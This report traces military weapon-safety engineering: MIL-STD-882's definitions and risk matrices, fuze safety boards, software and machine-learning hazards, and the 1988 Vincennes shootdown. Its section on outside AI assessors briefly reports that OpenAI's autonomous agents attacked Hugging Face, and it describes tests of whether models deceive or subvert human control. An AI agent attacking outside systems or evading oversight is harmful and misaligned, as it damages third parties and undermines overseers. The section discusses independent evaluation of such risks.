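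That reasoning favours starting the conversion with munitions that crews keep close to fuel and sleeping quarters, as they do on a carrier. A depot on land can leave more space between its stacks.

Evidence that the policy itself prevented disasters is limited. Cox calls the *Enterprise* fire the last major conflagration on an American carrier. But the first 15 years without another came before the 1984 policy, so better training, deck equipment and handling must account for much of the improvement.

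Old stocks remain the hardest part of the problem, because replacing most of them may not remove most of the danger. AN-M65s were only 12 percent of the bombs on *Forrestal*'s waiting aircraft, but eight of the nine or more bombs that exploded. Disposing of the oldest bombs first would therefore have greatly reduced the danger with little loss of stock. The Navy instead used them in 1967 because it was running out of new bombs, and a long war could create the same shortage again.

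## How MIL-STD-882 came to define hazards and mishaps, 1969 to 2026

MIL-STD-882 is the US military's general procedure for finding the dangers in any system it buys, from a truck to a missile, and deciding who may accept the ones that remain. It covers more than fuze standards, nuclear locks and insensitive munitions, which each deal with one kind of danger. Its definitions of "hazard" and "mishap" determine which harms engineers have to look for.

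System safety, the method behind MIL-STD-882, came out of aerospace. Engineers first applied it to missiles and the Apollo programme, and in 1962 its practitioners organized a professional society, according to O'Reilly's *Professional System Safety and Related Societies and Organizations*. The engineers wanted to find hazards during design instead of learning of them from accidents.

The Department of Defense issued the first MIL-STD-882 on 15 July 1969. *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008) says that the standard made a system safety programme mandatory for everything the department bought. Revision A, in 1977, required engineers to estimate how likely a hazard was as well as how bad its results could be, and it made risk acceptance central to the process. Revision B, in 1984, was the first to cover software in some detail, and revision C, in 1993, combined the software and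 hardware analyses.

Revision D, in 2000, was a product of procurement reform. The Pentagon wanted standards to specify what a contractor had to achieve but not how, so Revision D removed the detailed task descriptions. Government and industry later asked for them to be restored.

Revision E restored them in May 2012, after nine years of work. Walker's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) describes repeated drafts between 2004 and 2010. In January 2011, a senior Pentagon engineering office ordered changes to make the standard useful to fire, health and environmental specialists too. The office insisted that "hazard" remain a generic term, with no separate definition for each specialty. Each military service then had one vote, and every change needed unanimous agreement. The last public draft drew 522 comments, some about conflicting definitions.

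### How the wording changed

| Revision | Hazard | Mishap |
|---|---|---|
| A, 1977 | A condition that can result in a mishap | An unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment or property |
| C, 1993 | A condition that must exist for a mishap to happen | As in 1977, with damage to the environment added |
| D, 2000 | Any condition that can cause these kinds of harm | As in 1993 |
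| E, 2012 | A condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing these kinds of harm | An event that causes unintentional harm of these kinds, or a planned event that damages the environment |

The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) gave the example that fuel in the wrong place is a hazard, but the fuel itself is not. By the same reasoning, the explosive in a bomb is not a hazard, but explosive in a fire or behind an armed fuze is. The 1993 edition dropped the example. The department's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) defined a hazard as any condition that could injure or kill, which, read literally, includes every working warhead, wherever it is.

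Revision E narrowed the definition again by adding the word "unplanned". In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk to defence engineers, Rodriguez (2012) said the word emphasized that mishaps are typically not planned events. The new wording excludes a bomb falling towards the target its crew chose, because the crew planned the explosion that follows.

The 2012 definition of a mishap replaces "unplanned" with "unintentional" and applies it to the harm instead of the event. This excludes deaths that the user of a weapon meant to cause. The change usually makes no difference to what else counts as a mishap, but it can. If a test firing goes exactly to schedule and damages a technician's hearing, the event was planned but the injury was unintentional, so the firing is a mishap by the 2012 definition. The definition of a hazard in the same document does not quite match this, because it refers to a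 mishap as an unplanned event.

A further sentence extends "mishap" to negative environmental impacts "from planned events". Rodriguez says the drafters added it so that environmental specialists could use the method to assess risk. If exhaust from scheduled rocket tests slowly contaminates a stream, somebody needs to deal with the contamination even though every test went as planned.

The exception suggests that the drafters thought the basic definition might leave out harm that planners foresee and accept. Nobody running the tests wants to pollute the stream, so in everyday speech the pollution is unintentional. If the drafters had been confident that "unintentional" covered all unwanted side effects, they would not have needed the exception. It covers foreseen harm to the environment but not to people. This inference has limits, because the standard also has a task for analysing health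 hazards, and routine work can cause many of those.

Taken literally, the exception also has a strange result in combat. If a bomb destroys an enemy fuel depot as ordered, killing soldiers there, and the burning fuel poisons a river, the poisoning is a mishap but the deaths are not. The drafters were probably thinking of test ranges and workshops.

Since 1977 the standard has defined "safety" as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. No working bomb can meet this definition, which contains neither "unplanned" nor "unintentional". The 2012 text defines "system safety" more practically, as achieving acceptable risk within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost, which is the goal engineers work towards.

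### Three explosions

Suppose a bomb explodes and kills people while a crew is attaching it to an aircraft. Nobody planned the explosion or intended the deaths, so it is a mishap under every revision of the standard. The hazard might have been stray current in the bomb rack or a fuze that had armed itself, and engineers can look for both in advance.

Now suppose the same type of bomb destroys the ammunition depot the crew was ordered to attack. The destruction was intended, so the standard would count any environmental damage as a mishap, but not the loss of the depot. If it counted both, engineers could improve a weapon's safety record by making it less likely to destroy its target.

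A third bomb hits a school and kills children. The building became a school two years earlier, but the military's records still list it as a barracks, and a commander orders the attack. The bomb arms at the right distance, flies to the coordinates it was given and explodes as designed.

There is a good case for calling this a mishap, because the 2012 definition requires the harm to be unintentional and the commander did not intend to kill children. The Department of Defense defines a system as including personnel and data as well as hardware, so the old record was a faulty condition inside the system. Engineers identifying hazards must consider the system's intended use and its possible effects on the public.

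The argument against it is that a hazard has to lead to an unplanned event, and the strike was planned, down to the coordinates. The special rule for environmental damage also suggests that the standard excludes other harm from planned events.

Whether the event was planned depends on whether it is described as destroying the building at those coordinates, which somebody planned, or as destroying a school, which nobody did. Neither definition specifies which description to use. The environmental exception is also weaker evidence here than it seems, because it deals with side effects that planners can foresee, and the commander did not foresee this one. It would be more relevant if the building had been a barracks and the commander had knowingly accepted the deaths of civilians next door.

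The department's rules for reporting accidents do not settle the question either. Their definition of a mishap, as quoted in an Air Force glossary, includes injuries that military activities cause to people outside the department. That would cover the children, but the injury must still result from an unplanned event.

Taken alone, the 2012 definition of a mishap fits the school case fairly well, but the definition of a hazard fits it poorly. This matters because engineers start with hazards. If the old record counts as a hazard, somebody has to log it, look for a remedy such as software that rejects out-of-date target files, and get a named official to accept the remaining risk. If it does not, the programme's engineers can leave the problem to targeting staff and lawyers. A 2023 amendment added a definition of civilian harm to the standard.

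### The eight steps

The rocket that started the 1967 *Forrestal* fire can illustrate how the process in revision E works. The rocket's engineers did not follow that process, because the first MIL-STD-882 came out two years after the fire.

1. Document the approach. The programme lists the requirements that apply, including those for insensitive munitions, and sets up a system for tracking hazards.
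2. Identify the hazards. An engineer records that a surge of current could fire a rocket connected to a parked aircraft.
3. Assess the risk, by rating the severity and probability of the possible mishap.
4. Identify ways to reduce the risk, and estimate how much each would help.
5. Reduce the risk, by choosing among these measures and putting them into effect.
6. Verify that the measures are in place and that they work.
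7. Obtain formal acceptance of the risk before exposing anyone to it.
8. Manage the risk for the rest of the system's life, and assess it again when something changes.

The last step might have helped on *Forrestal*, where crews had begun connecting rockets and removing safety pins early to save time. A programme office following the 2012 rules would have to watch for changes in how people used the system and reassess the hazard.

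Engineers rate severity by the worst of several possible consequences. The standard gives these thresholds for harm to people and financial loss, and similar ones for environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
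| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Less than $100,000 |

The severity scale does not distinguish one death from many. An accident that kills one bomb loader and a fire that kills 134 sailors both count as catastrophic, so the rating alone gives an engineer no reason to work harder to prevent the fire. A programme may use a modified scale with formal approval.

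Probability has five levels, from frequent to improbable, and a sixth for hazards that no longer exist. Revision E removed most of the numbers from the probability table. It kept the guideline that "improbable" generally means less than one in a million and required each programme to record any other numbers it uses.

The rating can depend on whether it covers one weapon or the whole stock. Suppose each bomb has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding accidentally during its life. That is on the border of "improbable" for a single bomb, but the chance of at least one such explosion among 500,000 bombs is about 39 percent. The table therefore describes each level for both an individual item and the whole inventory.

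Severity and probability together determine the level of risk:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone is never rated below medium risk, however unlikely the accident, so a bomb with an excellent fuze is still a medium risk as long as it can explode. The only way to remove the rating is to eliminate the hazard, and the standard specifies that training, warnings and protective equipment cannot do that.

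### Why weapons engineers start with the second-best option

Revision E lists five ways to deal with a hazard, in decreasing order of effectiveness. Engineers should first try to eliminate it by choosing a different design or material. If they cannot, they should alter the design to make an accident less likely or less severe. The next options are engineered safety devices, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Revision D combined the first two, so it listed four.

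Designers can eliminate some of a weapon's hazards. For example, if a fuze contains no sensitive explosive, there is no sensitive detonator that a knock could set off. By the reasoning of the 1977 fuel example, the warhead's main charge is a hazard only when it might go off in the wrong place. But any charge that can explode where intended can, in principle, explode elsewhere, so designers cannot completely remove that possibility without removing the warhead's function.

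Most of the methods used on weapons therefore belong further down the list. Using a less sensitive explosive is a design alteration, which is the second option. The locks in a fuze and the strong links in a nuclear weapon are engineered devices, which are the third. The two-person rule is a procedure, so it belongs at the bottom.

The standard advises against relying on procedures, training or signs alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. *Forrestal* shows why, since the cable and the pin were hardware but protected the ship only as long as the crew followed the procedure. A switch that blocked the firing current until the aircraft reached the catapult would have depended less on a hurried crew. If it failed, though, it might have kept a rocket from firing in combat, so designers would have had to make it very reliable.

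### Who accepts the risk

Before anyone is exposed to a known hazard, a named authority has to accept the risk formally. According to Rodriguez, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks, a programme executive office accepts serious ones, and only the top acquisition official of the service or agency can accept high ones. For serious and high risks, a user representative at an equivalent level must also agree.

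MIL-STD-882 sets no upper limit on the risk that can be accepted. It defines acceptable risk as whatever the proper authority is willing to accept without further measures, and its risk matrix determines who that authority is. The advantage is that this person must sign, so an official cannot later claim that nobody made the decision. A weakness is that the programme manager, who signs for medium risks, is also responsible for the weapon's cost and schedule.

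The user's representative corrects some of that bias by speaking for the people who will handle the weapon or, during tests, for the command whose people are exposed. The children in the third example have no representative, even if engineers decide the outdated file is a hazard.

Officials used to accept the "residual" risk once, after engineers had finished their work. In March 2007 the department began to require officials to accept risks before any exposure to them, including during tests. Revision E then dropped the term "residual". Rodriguez says the old concept had encouraged programmes to "close" hazards and stop looking for further improvements.

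### Software that controls weapons

The matrix works badly for software. Engineers can estimate how often a spring breaks by testing many springs, but a program does not wear out, and a fault in it appears whenever the right conditions occur. The standard calls the probability of failure of a single software function difficult to determine at best, and does not allow engineers to base it on historical data. Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible mishap with how much control the software has.

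The result is an index from 1 to 5 that sets the "level of rigor", the minimum analysis and testing the software must undergo. The table shows the index for software that could contribute to a catastrophic mishap.

| Control category | What the software does | Index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware with no assured chance for anyone or anything else to intervene | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety tests |
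| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | 1 | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | 2 | The same, without analysis of the code |
| Influential | Gives operators information for decisions, but they need not act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety tests |
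| No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies information that affects safety | 5 | None |

If developers skip the required work on a program, they must record the program's contribution to the risk as high if its index is 1, or serious if it is 2. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of that risk.

Choosing the right category requires an accurate account of what people do. Suppose a program recommends buildings to attack and an officer approves each strike. The program has limited control if the officer has time and independent information. But if the officer approves hundreds of recommendations a day and almost never rejects one, the program comes close to choosing the targets, even though the diagram still shows a person between it and the weapon. There are similar doubts about how much control Patriot missile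 crews had when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Fitting machine learning into the standard

The standard already covers machine learning because it defines software as computer instructions and data that together enable a computer to perform a function, and a neural network's learned weights are such data. The hard part is carrying out the work the standard requires.

Engineers can analyse an ordinary program's code to work out what it will do. Code analysis reveals much less about a neural network, because most of the network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training. An engineer could check every line without learning whether the network will mistake a school bus for a military truck. The requirements are also harder to analyse, because developers often train the network on thousands of examples without writing a complete rule for what counts as a truck.

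Commercial models are also a problem because the standard's definition of software includes commercial products, so a programme might have to analyse a design that the vendor will not disclose. It could then record a high risk and ask an official to accept it. That would follow the rules, but the official would be accepting the risk in place of evidence about the model.

Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes how the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command is approaching these problems. Mutuel thinks current safety requirements are probably not suited to systems that use AI, and identifies seven points of concern, from collecting data to monitoring a system in use. Engineers have to ask, for example, whether the training data cover dangerous situations, and whether pruning a network to make it smaller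 has removed something important.

Training and testing may also not be independent, a problem similar to common-cause failure in a fuze. If the same mislabelled pictures appear in both datasets, the network can learn the error and pass the test because of it.

The office also distinguishes systems by how much people can control them. It expects to evaluate AI that assists people, works with them, or makes decisions a person can override, but does not expect requests to approve systems whose decisions nobody can override.

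To find hazards in such systems, Mutuel recommends supplementing the usual analyses with system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Analysts first list the losses that matter to each group affected by a system. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, including the people. Next they ask when each control action could be dangerous, which can happen in four ways:

- Nobody takes the action when it is needed.
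- Somebody takes the action when it is dangerous.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action continues for too long or stops too soon.

Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could come about. They do not have to assume that a part has failed.

This method handles the bombed school better than the definitions do, because the analyst does not have to decide first whether the strike was "planned". Releasing the bomb is a control action, and it is dangerous when the building is a school. The analyst would then look for explanations, such as a record that nobody updated or a correction that never reached the aircrew. Each explanation suggests a requirement or a test.

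The Army's example concerned a proposed scout aircraft and the drones it would launch. The analysts considered losses to noncombatants as well as to commanders, aircrew and ground troops. Mutuel reports that the work exposed missing interfaces in the system and produced new test cases. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because it does not show how many hazards the analysts missed or whether another method would have found the ones they found.

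STPA alone also does not estimate how often a dangerous action will occur, so engineers still struggle to choose a row in the risk matrix. Someone must also imagine the context in which an action becomes dangerous, which gets harder as a system can do more things in more places. Mutuel calls such methods a way forward but not a complete solution. The command has begun revising its software safety regulation to cover AI, including the rules for assigning control categories and levels of rigor.

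Engineers cannot wait for a finished method, because the rules already apply. DeLuca and Vega (2024) note in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that the Pentagon's engineering instruction directs lead engineers to use MIL-STD-882E, and that its directive on autonomous weapons also refers to the standard. In August 2021, the Department of Defense updated a separate safety guide for unmanned systems, which sets out principles for management, design and operation and assesses the state of AI. In the department's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022), DeLuca, the official responsible for specialty engineering, said that safety and test techniques would need to advance as unmanned systems became more autonomous.

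### Sixty-two gaps and no revision F

The Pentagon decided in February 2021 to set up a working group on the future of MIL-STD-882E. The group could recommend revising the standard, replacing parts of it, or cancelling it and using a civilian standard instead. Federal law favours civilian standards where agencies can lawfully and practically use them.

According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the group considered 31 civilian standards and set ten conditions for a replacement. It found only one candidate worth a full evaluation, an industry standard called GEIA-STD-0010, and rejected it in December 2022. Among other faults, GEIA-STD-0010 lacked two of the main features that make somebody responsible for a decision under MIL-STD-882E: a mandatory risk matrix and a requirement that officials accept a risk before exposing people to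 it.

A technical team began looking for gaps in revision E in May 2023 and expected to need two or three months. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that by October 2024 the team had identified 62 gaps, ranked them by priority and proposed a correction for each. The group had scheduled six meetings between August and October to review them. If the department chose to keep the standard, the Air Force would publish the changes in stages, starting with revisions F and G. Mutuel lists machine learning and civilian harm among the subjects for revision F.

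Revision F has still not replaced revision E. The Department of the Air Force (2026) cited revision E in safety rules dated 1 May, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the amended revision E as current. Smith calculated in 2008 that the standard had been revised about every eight years on average. More than fourteen years have passed since revision E, the longest interval in the standard's history.

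## Independent weapon safety boards and their AI counterparts of 2026

A programme manager who accepts a medium risk under MIL-STD-882 also has to deliver the weapon on time and within budget. Each American service therefore has a safety board outside the programme office to examine munitions before troops receive them. The Navy created its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after the carrier fires of the 1960s. Soto, a Navy fuze engineer, told a 2011 conference that on *Forrestal* two teams had each bypassed one safeguard, thinking the other safeguard would still protect the ship. Reviewers who look at the whole weapon and have no launch schedule to meet are more likely to notice such a mistake.

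### Who sits on the boards

The Navy's board belongs to an ordnance safety office within Naval Sea Systems Command, which reports to the Chief of Naval Operations. Since the late 1980s the board has given detailed work to specialist panels, including one for software and one for fuzes. The board's chair appoints the head of each panel, who chooses the members with the board's approval. In 2011 all 14 members of the fuze panel worked for the Navy. Six of them, including Soto, came from China Lake, where the Navy also develops fuzes.

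The Army's board also dates from the late 1960s. In his 2011 talk *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)*, Janow, then the board's chairman, traces its charter to the general in charge of Army Materiel Command. The board's voting members and technical advisers included specialists in explosives, electronics, software and human factors, as well as people from the Army's training and public health commands.

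A programme must bring the Army board any new fuze, any change that affects a fuze's safety, and any existing fuze it wants to use in a different weapon. A certified fuze may not pass in a new application, because another weapon can expose it to different forces. Janow complained that some contractors and defence officials had led customers to believe that it would pass automatically.

The Air Force's counterpart is the Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board, which reviews whole munitions and not only their fuzes.

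### One fuze from concept to approval

Suppose a Navy team is developing a fuze for a new missile. In the process Sauerlaender describes, the team works out the fuze's requirements from the missile's specification and compares several concepts. Reviewers approve the most promising one at a preliminary design review, and the team then gives the safety board a courtesy briefing. The board does not approve anything at this point, but its members can object to a poor choice of arming environment before the fuze is built.

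The team builds about five prototypes and then ten evaluation units, correcting faults as it finds them. After a critical design review, it builds another 40 to 50 units for formal qualification. The board must approve the fuze before future users try out the complete weapon, and it later gives final approval for "safety and suitability for service".

When the missile's users want a feature that conflicts with a safety standard, the designer has to explain the consequences, agree with the users on what to do, and record the reasons for the board. Sauerlaender adds that without such a record, the people involved often cannot remember why they made a choice.

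The fuze panel examines the evidence in detail. According to Soto, the team has to send the panel its evidence 21 days before a formal review. The evidence includes drawings of the safety features, a list of every explosive and energy source, a description of the conditions the fuze will meet during its life, and the results of its tests. It also includes a fault tree with an independent assessment, and a comparison of the design with each requirement in the standards. If the team wants to skip a test because a part resembles an approved one, it has to justify the comparison.

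The panel typically discusses the design with the team for four to six hours and then confers alone for at least two. It gives the team draft findings at the end, but they become final only when the full board accepts them. The team can later ask the panel to close a finding by submitting a written justification or presenting one at another formal review, but not at an informal meeting.

### When several services want the same weapon

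The Army reviews fuzes that it adopts from the other services, so a Navy approval does not carry over automatically. When services share a weapon, their boards examine it together in joint reviews. Janow expected his board to be an integral part of these reviews. Members of the Army and Air Force boards may also take part in the Navy's fuze panel.

Meeting together does not settle which tests a fuze has to pass. Programmes kept proposing widely different tests to the boards, so in 2004 the services' fuze engineers began writing a common minimum. *Fuze and ISD Qualification*, a set of slides on the 2007 draft, lists some demands that still differed:

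| Test | Army | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt: repeated hard knocks | Only fuzes with a barrier | All fuzes | Not required |
| Jumble: tumbling in a box | Only fuzes with a barrier | Not required | All fuzes |
| Five-foot drop, in sequence with heat, cold and vibration | Not required | Required | Not required |

A designer who wants all three services to buy a fuze must satisfy the strictest demand in each row. The draft also called for at least 30 fuzes to undergo the full sequence of environmental tests. If all 30 passed, an engineer could be 90 percent confident only that fewer than about 7 percent of such fuzes would fail. Because these tests can't show a failure rate as low as one in a million, the boards spend so much time on the design and the fault tree.

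### Can a board stop a weapon?

The Army board issues up to three certificates. An optional initial certificate supports early testing. The board must issue an interim certificate before initial production begins and a final one before the Army gives the fuze to troops.

Despite the word "mandatory", a design can proceed without the board's approval. In Janow's flowchart, if the board is not satisfied with a design, the official who decides whether the programme can move to its next stage may let it proceed without a certificate. Janow calls the board a "gatekeeper" but says that this official, the programme manager and the project team are ultimately responsible for safety. In the Navy, a design that fails a requirement can similarly go forward if the programme identifies the hazard, estimates the risk and gets an official at the appropriate level to accept that risk.

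There is a reasonable argument for letting an official make the final decision. In a war, soldiers may be in more danger without a new weapon than with an imperfect one, and a panel of fuze engineers is not well placed to compare those risks. But the official may be under pressure to field the weapon quickly. Soto and Janow show that officials can overrule a board, but neither says how often this has happened.

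The boards also make exceptions themselves. Some Army shells have to burst on command at a chosen point, often after passing over friendly troops. In the design Janow describes, one safeguard blocked the arming mechanism without locking it, and the fuze used stored energy to arm. Both features conflicted with the safety standards. The board accepted the design after rigorous tests of that safeguard with the other one missing, and because devices of that type had no record of firing without the correct signal. Janow seems not to have been fully satisfied, since he challenged his audience to find a better way.

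The boards are independent of the programme office but not of the service. Their ties to the service help, because few people outside the military laboratories know enough about fuzes to question a designer closely. But a reviewer from China Lake may have worked alongside the designer and learned the same methods, so both could overlook the same flaw, a human form of common-cause failure.

Senior officials can also press a board to work faster. In 2025, for example, the Pentagon set a 30-day limit for requests to arm small drones, although the Navy's fuze panel normally receives its evidence 21 days before it meets.

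Reviewers from outside the services have sometimes been much blunter, as the Drell panel was about nuclear weapons in 1990. The panel worked for Congress and could not withdraw a weapon itself, but the defense secretary took the SRAM-A missile off alert bombers that year.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, AI companies began to let outside assessors work in their offices. That summer, OpenAI's autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised assessors access similar to an employee's.

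Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before release. In the Navy, a courtesy briefing lets the board comment early, before a design becomes expensive to change.

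In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work. Its six members have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬 [Akinai], 2026), lists the exceptions, including customer data, privileged legal advice and the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and could leak it by accident.

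A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which work on differing terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

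| | Army and Navy boards | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Designs, analyses and test results that the programme has to supply | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Selected models, tests and records, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more |
| Criteria | Published safety standards | Anthropic's thresholds and METR's judgment | Transluce's judgment |
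| Publication | Findings go to the programme | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Power to stop a release | Can withhold approval, which a senior official can override | None in the announced terms | None in the announced terms |

The bottom row shows the most important difference. If the Army board refuses a certificate, the programme stops unless an official decides to go ahead, whereas Anthropic can carry on after an alarming report from METR unless its managers decide to stop. An assessor that can't block a project can still have influence by publishing, because customers, legislators and the company's own staff may act on the report. Its influence depends on what it can find out and how much of that the public gets to read.

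OpenAI has given the assessors less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees who know about a problem from coming forward. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen.

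OpenAI's terms on publication have improved, though. Contract excerpts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's new terms, under which OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can report what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm it.

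### What METR has published so far

METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In an October review, it accepted the company's conclusion that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. METR wrote the review under older terms that let Anthropic block publication, but Akinai reports that the company removed nothing.

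The next disagreement concerned AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review covered models as they stood on 15 July, and METR published it on 5 November. A weapon board gives its verdict before the weapon is fielded, but Anthropic could use these models for nearly four months before METR's verdict became public.

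Readers cannot easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and to give its main conclusions about risk, so the public has METR's informed opinion but little of the evidence behind it.

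*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic weakens the charge of bias, but not the objection about authority. That objection does not apply to the Navy's safety board, because a programme manager who dislikes a finding cannot dismiss the board.

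Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The Navy's panel would not count as independent by that test, because the Navy employs all its members. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation work. It would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

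### Auditors without a standard

A fuze panel can check a design against a standard line by line. The panel still has to interpret the rules, since it may accept a design that meets only the intent of a requirement, but everyone starts from the same text. AI assessors have no equivalent standard. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies also do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could show to be false. Transluce plans to use a published standard, AEF-1, but only to document the conditions under which its assessors worked.

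The same difficulty affects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic describes the relevant pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That would not by itself let an auditor stop a release. OpenAI says its four assessors fulfill its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but thinks the assessors fall well short of what Altman promised.

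The industry has also not agreed on how much an evaluator should see or how it should report its findings. Akinai notes that each company settles these terms by contract with each evaluator. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could help fund such evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence.

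## Weapons that worked as designed and hit the wrong aircraft, 1988 and 2003

A safety board can certify that a missile is unlikely to go off by accident, but somebody still has to choose the target. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. In the first weeks of the Iraq war of 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three aircrew. These deaths count as mishaps under MIL-STD-882E because nobody intended them, even though the missiles worked as designed.

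### Seven minutes aboard USS *Vincennes*

*Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles to them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The flight headed towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key about seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner.

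Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily inside a civil air corridor until the missiles hit it, but the crew thought it was an F-14 fighter diving to attack them.

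Military forces use a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship or battery sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft replies in one of several modes. The airliner replied throughout in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. But the mistake about its identity began about three minutes into the flight, when an operator saw a single Mode II reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

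Fogarty concluded that the operator had attributed another aircraft's signal to the airliner. The operator had selected the airliner as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment stayed trained on the airfield while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day could have allowed a signal from a military aircraft parked there to reach the ship. The main Aegis computer never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

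The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule and missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

The crew's memories of the altitude differ even more from the tapes:

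| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the Aegis tapes | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 20 nautical miles | Rising from 8,400 to about 10,000 feet | The aircraft had begun to descend |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Correct altitudes were available in the same room. The crew's radio warnings to the airliner gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Rogers also heard correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the sailor who relayed air reports began calling out that it was descending, and 20 to 30 seconds later Rogers decided to fire.

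The 7,800-foot reading was probably taken after the missiles struck. The wrecked airliner fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the strike, and Fogarty thinks one supervisor remembered the reading as an earlier one. The ship's report that day gave the altitude as 7,800 feet and descending, so an investigator without the tapes might have believed that figure.

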